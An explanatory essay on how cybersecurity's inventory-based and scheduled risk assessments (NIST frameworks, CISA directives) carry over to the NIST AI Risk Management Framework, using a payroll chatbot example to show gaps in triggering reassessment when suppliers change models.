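# Periodic, inventory-based risk assessment and fast-changing AI systems

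## How cybersecurity assesses risk: inventories, scheduled reviews and continuous monitoring

A cybersecurity risk assessment is an organisation's estimate of what could go wrong with its computers, software and data, how likely each failure is, and how much damage it would do. Most organisations start from an asset inventory, a maintained list of the systems, software, data and services whose risks they manage. They assess what is on the list, decide which risks to reduce and which to accept, and repeat the process on a schedule or when somebody records a change. In the United States, most of the reference documents for this work come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. Federal agencies must follow much of its security guidance, and private companies adopt it voluntarily.

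Organisations now use the same method for artificial intelligence, but it is not clear that it fits. AI systems can turn out to have abilities that nobody specified. A supplier can change a hosted system without changing its name, other people can make modified copies of it, and it may behave differently in tests than in use. Cybersecurity began to move away from scheduled reviews more than a decade ago, so the usual complaint that a yearly review is too slow is partly out of date. The harder problem comes from the features that faster versions of the method still share with slower ones.

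### Terms

An asset is anything an organisation needs to do its work. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024), a catalogue of security outcomes that any organisation can adopt, counts data, hardware, software, systems, facilities, services and people as assets. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that someone could exploit. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. The glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, lists unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, and denial of service as ways the harm can occur. A control is a safeguard, such as a login rule, a backup or a firewall. Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be.

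An AI model is a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples. Programmers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can determine that behaviour by reading the weights the way an engineer reads source code. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data access, safeguards and users. In an evaluation, people run a model or a system on chosen tasks and score the results.

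### One payroll server, from listing to signature

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A federal agency assessing its risk starts under Identify, where NIST asks for inventories of hardware; software, services and systems; services that suppliers provide; and designated types of data. For a server that pays 4,000 employees, the agency would list six entries: the machine, its operating system, the payroll application, the database, the outside service that sends payment files to the bank, and the salary and bank records. It would then rank these by how much its mission depends on them, with payroll near the top, at least in the last week of the month.

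Risk assessment is also part of Identify. Staff find and record vulnerabilities, record internal and external threats, estimate likelihoods and impacts, choose responses, and check how later changes affect risk. The framework doesn't prescribe a method, but an agency can use NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), or SP 800-30, which covers preparing an assessment, conducting it and keeping the results up to date. Its four risk factors are threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability.

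Suppose the payroll application requires only a password, and a thief could use a stolen one to redirect salaries to his own account. The assessors rate how likely someone is to try this and how likely an attempt is to do harm, on a scale from very low to very high. They rate both high, since criminals target payroll systems and passwords leak. They also rate the impact high, because thousands of people could miss a month's pay, so the overall risk is high. The agency then adds two controls, a second login factor and a phone call to the employee before anyone changes bank details. Thieves will try as often as before, but they will rarely succeed. The overall likelihood falls to moderate while the impact stays high, which lowers the risk to moderate.

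These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and two competent teams could differ by a step or more. They are still credible because security staff can draw on decades of incidents, many of them on servers much like this one.

A senior manager then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and is accountable for it on the agency's behalf. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) calls this person the authorising official. The official receives the security plan, the assessors' findings and a dated list of weaknesses still to fix. The official then either signs an authorisation to operate, possibly with conditions, or refuses, in which case the server stays off.

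For years, that signature expired. Federal policy required agencies to reauthorise each system every three years. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reports that the requirement was 14 years old when NIST published a guide to moving beyond it. Microsoft releases security patches monthly, so a Windows machine like the payroll server would go through 36 rounds of patches between one signature and the next, and by the third year the file would be out of date.

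### From reauthorisation to ongoing authorisation

By 2011, NIST had published an alternative in SP 800-137, its guide to continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring there means keeping awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats current enough to support decisions about risk, which does not require watching everything constantly. The organisation decides how often to check each control based on how quickly the control can fail and how much depends on it. For example, the payroll server's logs might feed an alarm all day, while someone reviews the list of user accounts monthly and the locks on the server room once a year.

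In memorandum M-14-03, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, directed NIST to write a process for ongoing assessment and authorisation. NIST's *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* followed in June 2014. Even then, GovInfoSecurity described some chief information officers and security chiefs as slow to make the change to ongoing authorisation. The second revision of SP 800-37 replaced that guidance in 2018, and NIST (2021) lists a greater reliance on continuous monitoring among the differences from the previous revision.

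Under ongoing authorisation the official signs a different kind of document. The advice in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a practical guide for teams seeking federal approval, is to put a review frequency into the memorandum in place of an end date. At each review the official looks at current monitoring data and either accepts the risk again or does not. That is the time-driven half. Events can also start a review out of turn, and NIST gives a fairly long list of them in SP 800-37:

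- new information about threats, vulnerabilities or impacts;
- a rise in the number of weaknesses that monitoring turns up;
- new missions or business requirements;
- a significant change in the findings of the risk assessment;
- a significant change to the system, its controls or its surroundings;
- a breach of a threshold that the organisation has set for itself;
- a new authorising official.

NIST's examples of significant changes are mostly things an engineer does to a system, such as installing a new operating system, replacing hardware, opening network ports or changing the encryption. If the agency upgrades its payroll database in March, the official reviews the system again that month instead of waiting for the next scheduled review, as long as somebody knows about the upgrade.

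### Clocks that run in days

NIST leaves the frequencies to each organisation, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, sets them in binding operational directives. Civilian agencies must follow these directives, which do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

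CISA's *BOD 23-01* (October 2022) gave agencies until April 2023 to start automated asset discovery every 7 days and vulnerability scans of everything discovered every 14 days. Discovery identifies which network addresses have a device behind them. The scan records each device's operating system, applications and open ports, and compares them with lists of known flaws. Agencies must refresh those lists within 24 hours of a vendor's update, send results to a central dashboard within 72 hours, and be able to begin a special search within 72 hours of a request from CISA. The last duty is event-driven and may be the most useful of these when a serious flaw is disclosed.

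CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from November 2021, created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) and gave agencies two weeks to repair each flaw in it, or six months if the flaw's public identifier dated from before 2021. The reasoning was that agencies with thousands of patches waiting should start with the flaws attackers had actually used, which were fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Attackers were using 42% of those on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. An agency could therefore comply fully with the 14-day scan requirement and still look for many of these flaws only after attackers had started to use them.

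CISA reworked the scheme on 10 June 2026 with a new directive, BOD 26-04, which it says harmonises and improves BOD 22-01 and BOD 19-02, an older directive on internet-facing systems (CISA, 2026). Tenable, a vendor of vulnerability scanners, treats BOD 22-01 as revoked. CISA does not list BOD 23-01 among the reworked directives, so its 7-day and 14-day intervals appear to remain in force.

The KEV catalogue survives as one of four factors. The others are whether untrusted parties can reach the asset over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether success gives them total or only partial control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations, which reduce to this grid:

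| | Hard to automate, partial control | Hard to automate, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | next major upgrade | next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

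Suppose the payroll server has a flaw that would give an attacker total control but is hard to automate, and the server sits inside the agency's network. The repair can wait for the next major upgrade. If CISA then learns that a criminal group is using the flaw and adds it to the catalogue, the agency has 14 days to fix it, even though the server hasn't changed. If a technician then opens the server to the internet so that staff can see their payslips from home, the agency has three days and must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. The rule reduces event-driven reassessment to a lookup table, and no compulsory rule has moved much further from the three-year review.

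The directive is still new. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) gives a 180-day deadline, 7 December 2026, for a process that continuously identifies and tags publicly reachable assets. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has made its own new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by the same date.

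FedRAMP was already moving in this direction. Under its older process, cloud providers scan for vulnerabilities monthly and an independent assessor reviews them every year. FedRAMP 20x, which launched in March 2025 and began with pilots, replaces much of the written description of providers' controls with automated checks of "key security indicators", and these checks can run again whenever the service changes. When the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, it similarly criticised static checklists and manual paperwork. The construct has five phases (design, building, testing, onboarding and operations), and its guiding principles include automation and continuous monitoring. The announcement set out principles but no fixed intervals like CISA's, so how often a given weapon or payroll system is reviewed will depend on the rules that implement the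 construct.

### Three assumptions behind both the slow and the fast forms

In its current cybersecurity framework, NIST says that work under Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect should "happen continuously". Checking systems only once a year is therefore bad or outdated practice. NIST applies the same approach to AI systems and refers readers to its separate AI Risk Management Framework for risks that go beyond security.

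A seven-day scan and a three-year review both assume that the item on the list is the one running, that its properties change only when somebody records a change or finds a flaw, and that its faults fall into known classes that shared catalogues can describe. These assumptions are roughly true for ordinary software, which is a large part of why the method works as well as it does.

When a scanner reports version 12.4 of the payroll application, it has matched a label. The label is informative because the vendor ships the same files to every customer, and an administrator with doubts can compute a digital fingerprint of a file and compare it with the vendor's. Agencies often don't get that far because their inventories are incomplete. People plug in devices that nobody registered. IANS Research reports that many civilian agencies had blocked the addresses from which CISA scans them, and CISA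 now requires them to lift the blocks immediately. BOD 23-01 also excludes containers (packages of software that may run for only a few minutes) and software that a third party manages and delivers as a service, so an agency can comply fully without scanning either.

A complete inventory can still be wrong if someone tampers with a supplier's software before its release. CISA justified BOD 23-01 partly by the gap in its view of federal networks that the SolarWinds intrusions had exposed. In that campaign, which came to light in December 2020, attackers inserted their own code into the vendor's build process, and customers installed a properly signed update with the expected name and version number. An inventory would have shown the right product, and the fingerprint would have matched the vendor's. Such cases are rare, but they show that how far a label can be trusted depends on the supplier's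 control over what is released under it.

The assumption about change has a stronger basis. A payroll program behaves the same from one day to the next unless someone patches it, reconfigures it or gives it different data. The framework therefore calls for organisations to manage, record and track changes and assess them for risk. The significant changes in SP 800-37 are the kind that produce a work order. A newly discovered flaw also fits the assumption, because the flaw was already in the code and only the defenders' knowledge has changed. The agency learns of the flaw through a feed, which it checks against its inventory.

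Organisations often break this assumption in small ways. The technician who opened the payroll server to the internet may have told no one, which is why CISA requires agencies to search for exposed assets rather than just list them. Scanning more often works because anyone who scans for an open port can find it. It is much less clear what a scanner should look for in an AI model. People can find new abilities in a model by prompting it better or giving it better tools, even when its weights have not changed and there is no work order to check or open port to detect.

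Shared catalogues save more labour than any other part of the method. Because thousands of organisations run the same software, one researcher's finding applies to all of them. The finding gets a public identifier and usually a severity score, and may also get a patch. When CISA wrote its guidance on BOD 22-01, the US national database held more than 160,000 such entries. A payroll office can use the catalogue to check whether its database software is a version with a known flaw, without having to understand the flaw itself.

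Vulnerability catalogues have well-known gaps. They don't include flaws that only an attacker has found. CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only if it has an identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so a flaw with no remedy is left out even if attackers use it heavily. Outside catalogues also don't cover mistakes in code that an agency's own programmers wrote, such as part of its payroll application. Severity scores can mislead too, because attackers combine flaws that look minor individually. AI is putting growing pressure on the catalogues as well. In a blog post that CyberScoop quotes, CISA officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring wrote that AI is "vastly increasing the pace at which new vulnerabilities are discovered".

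Faster cataloguing would help with most of that, but not with a problem that doesn't fit the categories. In the standard definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a threat arrives through unauthorised access, tampering, disclosure or denial of service. If a model turns out to be good at writing attack code, that skill is not a weakness in the model, and a customer who uses it through a paid account has not gained unauthorised access to anything. An assessor could stretch the definitions to cover this case, perhaps by treating the customer's victims as the assets at risk, but the agency's inventory lists only the agency's own assets.

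Cloud services make all three assumptions less reliable, and they are the closest thing in ordinary cybersecurity to a hosted AI model. The agency sees a product name and a login page, while the provider decides what runs behind them, when to change it and which flaws to disclose. Under BOD 22-01, CISA made each agency responsible for listing its systems in third-party environments and asking the providers about them directly, with commercial providers reporting the status of unrepaired flaws to the agency. BOD 26-04 still relies on contracts. According to Inside Privacy, the directive binds contractors only if their contract applies it to them, and agencies have to review their contracts for changes they may need.

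That arrangement is tolerable for a payroll database in the cloud, because the provider and the customer agree on what a flaw is and the provider has a patch date to report. If the agency then adds an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about their payslips, the model's weights will most likely be on the supplier's machines and the inventory will list a product name. The contract probably won't require the supplier to report changes in what the model can do.

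## Repeated assessment in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile

An organisation that runs something like the payslip assistant can use NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary and meant for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It defines risk much as cybersecurity staff do, but it counts a wider range of harm, including harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. An assessor who worries about a model's skill at writing attack code can therefore count harm to outside victims directly, without treating it as harm to the organisation's own assets.

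The framework lists outcomes, such as having a way to inventory AI systems, and each organisation decides how to reach them and how much risk to tolerate. NIST often mentions repeated assessment. For this to be useful in practice, a company needs to be able to tell from the text when its next assessment is due.

### The four functions and the AI lifecycle

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the framework's outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, training, lines of responsibility and dealings with suppliers across the organisation. Under Map, staff establish what a particular system is for, who will use it, what it can do and whom it could harm, and then make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they test the system and track its risks. Under Manage, they decide which risks to deal with first, with what resources, and what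 to do when something goes wrong.

NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first, then move to Map and on to Measure or Manage, but it allows any order and wants the process to be iterative. For example, a team testing the payslip assistant might find that employees ask it for tax advice, and would then go back to Map to identify who could be harmed by a wrong answer.

The functions apply across an AI lifecycle that NIST adapted from the OECD. It runs from planning and design through data collection, model building and deployment to operation and monitoring. Different organisations often handle different stages. A supplier may not know how customers will use its model, and NIST warns that the supplier may not disclose how it measured risk. Testing belongs in every stage, and during operation it includes tracking incidents, recalibrating models and looking for "emergent properties".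 NIST also warns that an early measurement may differ from a later one, because some risks are latent at first and grow as a system changes. Laboratory results may also differ from what happens in use.

The AI RMF Playbook is an online companion that suggests steps for reaching the framework's outcomes, and organisations can use whichever parts they find useful. NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently and add readers' comments twice a year. It promised to review the framework itself regularly, but expected a review with formal public input only by 2028.

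### Where NIST asks for repetition

In the Core, NIST calls for risk management to be "continuous, timely" and to cover the whole lifecycle, with tests before deployment and regularly during operation. The outcomes that deal most directly with repetition are these:

| Outcome | What the organisation does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Monitors and reviews its risk management process and the results | Ongoing, with periodic reviews at a frequency it chooses |
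| Govern 1.6 | Has a way to inventory its AI systems | Not stated |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitors how the system and its components function and behave | While the system is in production |
| Measure 3.1 | Identifies and tracks existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | Regularly |
| Measure 3.2 | Considers how to track risks that are hard to measure or have no metric yet | Not stated |
| Measure 3.3 | Lets users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes | Not stated |
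| Manage 2.3 | Responds to a previously unknown risk and recovers from it | When someone identifies the risk |
| Manage 2.4 | Can replace, disconnect or deactivate a system | When performance or outcomes don't fit the intended use |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitors the pre-trained models it has built on | During regular monitoring and maintenance |
| Manage 4.1 | Carries out a monitoring plan that covers user input, appeals, incidents, change management and retirement | After deployment |
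| Manage 4.2 | Builds measurable improvements into updates | With each update, alongside regular contact with interested parties |
| Manage 4.3 | Tracks incidents and errors and tells the people affected | When they occur |

The framework does not specify how often a company should repeat its reviews. This is defensible, since the framework has to serve both a company that uses AI to compress video and one that uses it to diagnose patients, and no single interval would suit both. But a company that reviews its chatbot every three years and one that reviews it every week could both claim to have met Govern 1.5. The review under Govern 1.5 is also a review of the risk management process, so a company could carry it out faithfully without testing the chatbot again.

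NIST's strongest language about change is in the text around the outcomes, where it tells users to keep applying each function as things evolve. For Map, it lists changes in context, capabilities, risks, benefits and potential impacts, and for Measure, changes in knowledge, methodologies, risks and impacts. Because only the instruction for Map mentions capabilities, a company that follows the text closely would redo Map when its model became more capable, then test any new risks it found. This is close to capability-triggered assessment, in which a measured or expected rise in capability prompts a new assessment. However, NIST does not explain how the company would learn of the rise, and the tests that might reveal it come under Measure.

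The order of the functions makes this worse. NIST asks organisations to monitor systems in production and to evaluate safety, security, privacy and fairness "as identified in the map function", so staff list the risks first and then measure what is on the list. If nobody thought of a risk while mapping, the routine tests will probably miss it too, and the organisation depends on Measure 3.1, where NIST asks it to look for unanticipated and emergent risks. Measure 3.1 may be the most important outcome in the table for a general-purpose model, but it is one of the hardest to carry out because NIST gives no method for it.

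### Drift, pre-trained models and maintenance in Appendix B

NIST knew that the older approach would work less well for AI. Appendix B of the framework lists ways AI risks differ from those of traditional software, several of which concern assessments going out of date.

One is drift, the gradual loss of fit between a system and the conditions it works in. The appendix lists data, model and concept drift but does not define them. In common usage, data drift means that the inputs change, as when a company buys a Spanish firm and its new employees ask about their payslips in Spanish. Concept drift means that the right answer changes, as when the government changes the tax bands. Model drift usually means that the model's performance declines for reasons like these. NIST says that drift may mean an AI system needs more frequent maintenance than ordinary software, as well as triggers for carrying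 it out. The appendix gives no example of a trigger or a threshold for one.

A trigger for drift would also miss some changes in what a system can do. Staff would normally base the trigger on a measure of how well the system does its job, such as the share of payslip questions it answers correctly. If the supplier's new model answers those questions just as well but can also find security flaws in the payroll software, the measure doesn't change and nobody investigates. Manage 2.4 has a similar limit, because NIST ties deactivation to results that are inconsistent with the intended use.

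Two of the risks listed in the appendix concern pre-trained models, which a developer trains on a large body of data and others then adapt. NIST says these models can improve performance but can also increase statistical uncertainty and cause problems with bias, scientific validity and reproducibility. It adds that failures are harder to predict when they arise from the emergent properties of large pre-trained models. Changes during training, intended or not, may also fundamentally alter how a system performs.

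In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST tells organisations to test AI software regularly. It also says that they may find it difficult to do so, or even to determine what to test, because AI systems do not go through the same controls as ordinary code.

### Suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile

In July 2024, NIST added a companion document for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile after its subtitle, covers twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. It suggests actions for many of the framework's outcomes, and these actions are much more specific than the outcomes.

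NIST suggests that each inventory entry include the underlying foundation model (the large general model that a product is built on), its version, how users reach it, known problems and the people responsible for oversight. A company that keeps the version field current can compare it with the supplier's announcements. But NIST also suggests that organisations define exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. A payslip assistant built into a payroll package could easily be exempt and never get an entry.

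Under Govern 1.5, which covers periodic review, NIST suggests assigning responsibility for reviewing incident monitoring and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), studying each incident after the response, and keeping the history of past tests. None of these actions involves testing the model again. NIST's more useful suggestion, under Govern 1.2, is to set policies for evaluating "risk-relevant capabilities" and the robustness of safety measures before deployment and on an ongoing basis, using both internal and external evaluators. It also suggests that, before starting development, developers of highly capable models prepare a plan for periodic tests of abilities related to weapons and offensive cyber operations.

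NIST comes closest to naming events when it turns to re-evaluation. It suggests that organisations reassess:

- a model after they fine-tune it or connect it to retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input;
- a third-party model that they deploy for a use the initial tests did not cover;
- the risks of a model that they adapt to a new domain, with a warning system to detect when people have started using it in one;
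- safety features of a fine-tuned model when the risk exceeds what the organisation will tolerate.

The last of these is nearly circular, because a company would normally need the re-evaluation to find out that the risk had grown too large. NIST also suggests reviewing safeguards regularly, especially in novel circumstances, and revisiting why the organisation first judged the system safe to deploy. This second suggestion is valuable because a team that wrote "the model cannot do X" in January has a specific claim to check in June.

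For models from suppliers, NIST suggests contract clauses that let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes. It also suggests policies for continuous monitoring and reviews of the supplier's published documentation. It recommends that contracts assign liability for changes to a system over time, such as fine-tuning and drift, and that customers ask suppliers to report serious incidents. It does not suggest asking for notice before the supplier changes the model. For many customers, that clause would be more useful than incident reporting, because a replacement that works as the supplier intended is not an incident.

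NIST recommends procedures for monitoring deployed systems, particularly for false statements and for risks related to weapons or cyberattacks. It also recommends some real-time monitoring of generated content that alerts a person when the content departs from the desired standard. But the Profile lists no actions under Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring a system in production, or Measure 3.1, which covers identifying unanticipated risks. This is probably because NIST's public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, tests before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST says that it may add the missing outcomes later.

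The actions on halting are firmer. NIST suggests that organisations have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, write specific criteria for deactivation, review the criteria regularly, and pass incidents to their risk authority when a system meets them. NIST had written in the framework itself that where severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk.

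It is less clear how an organisation would recognise a catastrophic risk in time. In the Profile, NIST acknowledges that some risks of generative AI are unknown, and therefore hard to evaluate, because the systems' future scale, complexity and capabilities are uncertain. Yet it covers only risks with an existing empirical evidence base and leaves out "speculative risks" of more advanced future systems. This restriction is reasonable, since a list of every imaginable danger would give companies no sense of where to begin. But it also means that a risk enters the Profile only after somebody has demonstrated it and NIST has revised the text. In 2024, for instance, NIST reported that, according to recent studies, language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine could provide. NIST limited this conclusion to the models of the time, and the sentence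 is unchanged in 2026, so readers have to look elsewhere for results on current models.

### When a supplier replaces the model

Suppose a company with 4,000 employees puts a payslip chatbot built on a supplier's model on its staff website in January. Before launch, testers ask it 500 payslip questions and get 490 correct answers. They also try 50 times to make it reveal a colleague's salary, and it refuses every time. In June the supplier moves the product to a newer model, keeps its name and mentions the change in a release note.

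The company's inventory entry under Govern 1.6 now gives the wrong version. NIST expects the company to monitor third-party resources regularly (Manage 3.1) and to have a plan that includes change management (Manage 4.1). The model's capabilities have probably changed, so the Map function applies again. The company should also have shown that the system it deploys is valid and reliable (Measure 2.5), but January's evidence is about a different model. A conscientious company would conclude from these outcomes that it has to retest.

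A busy company could find reasons to delay re-testing its payslip chatbot after the supplier has replaced the model. The company has not fine-tuned anything, payslips are not a new domain, and it connected the chatbot to its payslip records in January, before the tests. NIST does suggest re-assessing third-party models deployed for uses "not evaluated in initial testing". The more natural reading is that the use must be new, and this one isn't, though one could argue that nobody has evaluated the new model for any use. The Profile does not list a supplier's replacement of the model among its suggested reasons to test again, although this must be one of the most common changes for most companies.

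If the company decides to retest, NIST lets it choose when. Testing would be safest before employees start using the new model, but the supplier may have switched every customer over on the same day. The company could take the chatbot offline until the tests are finished, or leave it running and accept the risk for a week or two. The AI framework has no equivalent to the rule in SP 800-37, the security guide for federal systems, under which a significant change to a system can trigger an unscheduled review by the authorising official.

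The company also decides what evidence to use. Suppose testers put 500 fresh questions to the new model and get 480 correct answers, down from 490 with the old one. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time by chance, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive. NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results, which would show this, but it sets no standard for how much decline matters. January's questions also cover only the risks the company had identified by then. If the new model is much better at following multi-step instructions, a dishonest employee might get it to assemble a colleague's salary from several innocent-looking answers, and a test made up of 50 direct requests for the figure would not reveal this. Someone has to write new tests, and NIST's call to track unanticipated risks gives little guidance on how to do so.

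Under Manage 2.4, the company should have assigned responsibility for deactivating the chatbot, and under Govern 2.3, its executives are responsible for decisions about AI risk. NIST leaves the company to choose the person and the criteria. The company can switch off its chatbot and send employees to the payroll office, and the Profile sensibly recommends testing such fallbacks, including manual ones. But the company cannot withdraw the model, which the supplier may be running for thousands of other customers. NIST writes that deployment should cease in the face of catastrophic risk, but it does not specify which of these parties has to act, and a voluntary framework could not compel any of them.

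### How far the framework inherits the older design

Critics can reasonably argue that NIST took a periodic, inventory-based method from cybersecurity and applied it to AI. Govern 1.6 includes an inventory and Govern 1.5 periodic review. NIST's measurement outcomes mostly start from a list that staff drew up under Map. NIST's usual word for frequency is "regularly," which fits almost any schedule.

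NIST sets no fixed intervals for assessment and explicitly calls for continuous risk management, so the "periodic" part of this charge is fairly weak. It asks organisations to monitor systems in production and to revisit each function as circumstances change. A company that reviews its chatbot once a year and ignores it in between is not following NIST's recommendations. In Appendix B, NIST also acknowledges that guidance that predates the framework fell short on generative AI, third-party models and fine-tuning, and presents older cybersecurity frameworks as useful mainly for security and privacy.

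"Inventory-based" describes the NIST framework more accurately than "periodic" does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines how well established risk management fits frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. It argues that most AI-specific risk standards predate such systems and suit narrow ones with a defined job. Its discussion of scope applies directly to the framework's Map function, in which an organisation specifies its reasons for developing a system and the system's features, requirements, stakeholders and relevant settings. This works well for software that reads X-rays. For a general-purpose model, the paper argues that decision-makers also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature because capabilities depend on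 prompts, connected tools and the other systems a model interacts with. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

This evidence supports only a limited criticism of NIST. The narrow-AI standards that Ziosi and colleagues name are the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, and they count NIST's 2024 work among current efforts to improve risk management for frontier AI. NIST does ask organisations to consider risks beyond intended use, so the complaint from Ziosi and colleagues is partly about the lack of good methods for doing it. They also exclude monitoring and review to keep the paper manageable. Their work therefore supports the claim that the initial list of risks will be incomplete, but it doesn't show whether repeated assessment under the framework would find the missing ones.

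*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, a 2024 paper by Shaun Ee and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that frontier developers begin with the kind of functions found in NIST's frameworks, because these already exist and help reveal neglected areas of work. Developers would then add a detailed lifecycle for frontier models and catalogues of attackers' techniques like those that cybersecurity staff already use. This approach seems sensible but limited. A developer that compares its activities with the four functions may well notice that it has no plan for shutting a system down, but it would not learn which change in a model should start a new assessment.

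NIST's AI framework arguably inherited too little from cybersecurity about which events should prompt reassessment. SP 800-37 lists such events, so a federal agency could plausibly treat a replaced model like a new operating system and review the chatbot that month. A company that uses only the AI framework is told to manage risk continuously, but the Profile names just a few events that call for re-evaluation, and most of them concern the company's own changes to a model, not the supplier's. The company could easily add a trigger for new model versions to its own policy, and NIST's text would not prevent it. A trigger for new capabilities would be much harder to write because the company would first need a way to measure them.

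### The revision in progress

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice that accompanies NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Those deletions would most obviously affect the outcomes on workforce diversity, and perhaps the one on environmental impact. They would not require changes to the outcomes on inventories, periodic review, monitoring or deactivation, though NIST could revise those too.

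In late August 2026, NIST's overview page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed a revised version as in progress, with no release date. In June, the framework's main page offered version 1.0 for download and listed the July 2024 Profile beside it. The main page also announced an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to point operators towards specific risk management practices. That profile could be a good place for more definite triggers, because it is easier to write rules for a group of operators with similar systems than for every user of AI.

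Several unofficial websites have announced an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST did not mention one on its own pages in summer 2026. Under NIST's 2023 numbering rule, the first digit changes only for a major revision, and the digit after the point changes for a minor one. If NIST made only the Action Plan's deletions, the new version would more naturally be 1.1.

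## What an AI inventory has to record, and how soon it is out of date

A company that wants to reassess risk with every new model version needs an inventory that records which version it is running. An entry could identify an AI system by the product the company bought, the name of the model inside it, a dated snapshot of that model, or the exact weights file. It could also describe the full configuration, meaning the model with its settings, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards. The choice matters because a change that doesn't alter the entry won't prompt a reassessment.

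### One entry for an AI agent

Suppose the company with the payslip chatbot replaces it with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Employees email the agent when their pay looks wrong. It looks up their records, works out the error and drafts a correction for a payroll clerk to approve. A full entry might read as follows, with invented names:

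| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | PayHelp, from a payroll software vendor |
| Model name | Model M, from an AI company that supplies the vendor |
| Dated snapshot | Version of 3 March 2026 |
| Weights file | No fingerprint, because the AI company hosts the model |
| Instructions and settings | Two pages from the HR department, edited 9 April; medium reasoning effort |
| Tools and permissions | Reads email and payslips; drafts corrections but cannot submit them |
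| Data sources | Payroll database, staff handbook, tax tables |
| Safeguards | Vendor's content filter; clerk approves each correction |

Most inventories will include only a line or two of this. The next table shows which events would change the entry, depending on what the company records.

| Event | Product | Model name | Dated snapshot | Weights file | Full configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
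| Vendor moves to the next named model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI company issues a new dated version of M | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI company alters the weights and keeps the date | No | No | No | Yes | Only with a fingerprint |
| HR rewrites the instructions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| IT lets the agent submit corrections itself | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vendor relaxes its content filter | No | No | No | No | Only if the vendor reports it |
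| An employee finds wording that gets the agent to do something new | No | No | No | No | No |

The change in permissions is probably the most dangerous of these. The model is the same, but the agent can now change people's pay without a clerk, and an inventory of models would not show the difference.

One model name can cover several versions and settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, dated April, June and September 2025, and scores each separately. It also lists test runs of Claude Opus 4.6 at several settings, from no extended reasoning to the maximum. A company could change the setting without changing the model's name or date.

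A fingerprint of the weights is exact, but customers of a hosted model can't compute one because they don't have the file, and they often can't tell when the supplier changes something without changing the model's name. A company that runs its own copy can compute the fingerprint, but learns from it only that the file has changed. A harmless conversion to another file format changes the fingerprint, and so does retraining that removes the model's safety behaviour.

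The full configuration captures the most, but it changes constantly; the payroll database alone changes every payday. A company that reassessed the agent each time would soon stop doing so. A sensible compromise is to log the whole configuration automatically but start a review only when certain fields change. For this agent, those would be the model version, tools, permissions and safeguards. Somebody would still have to judge whether a rewritten instruction matters, since one added sentence can change what an agent does more than a month of new data.

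### What an AI bill of materials records

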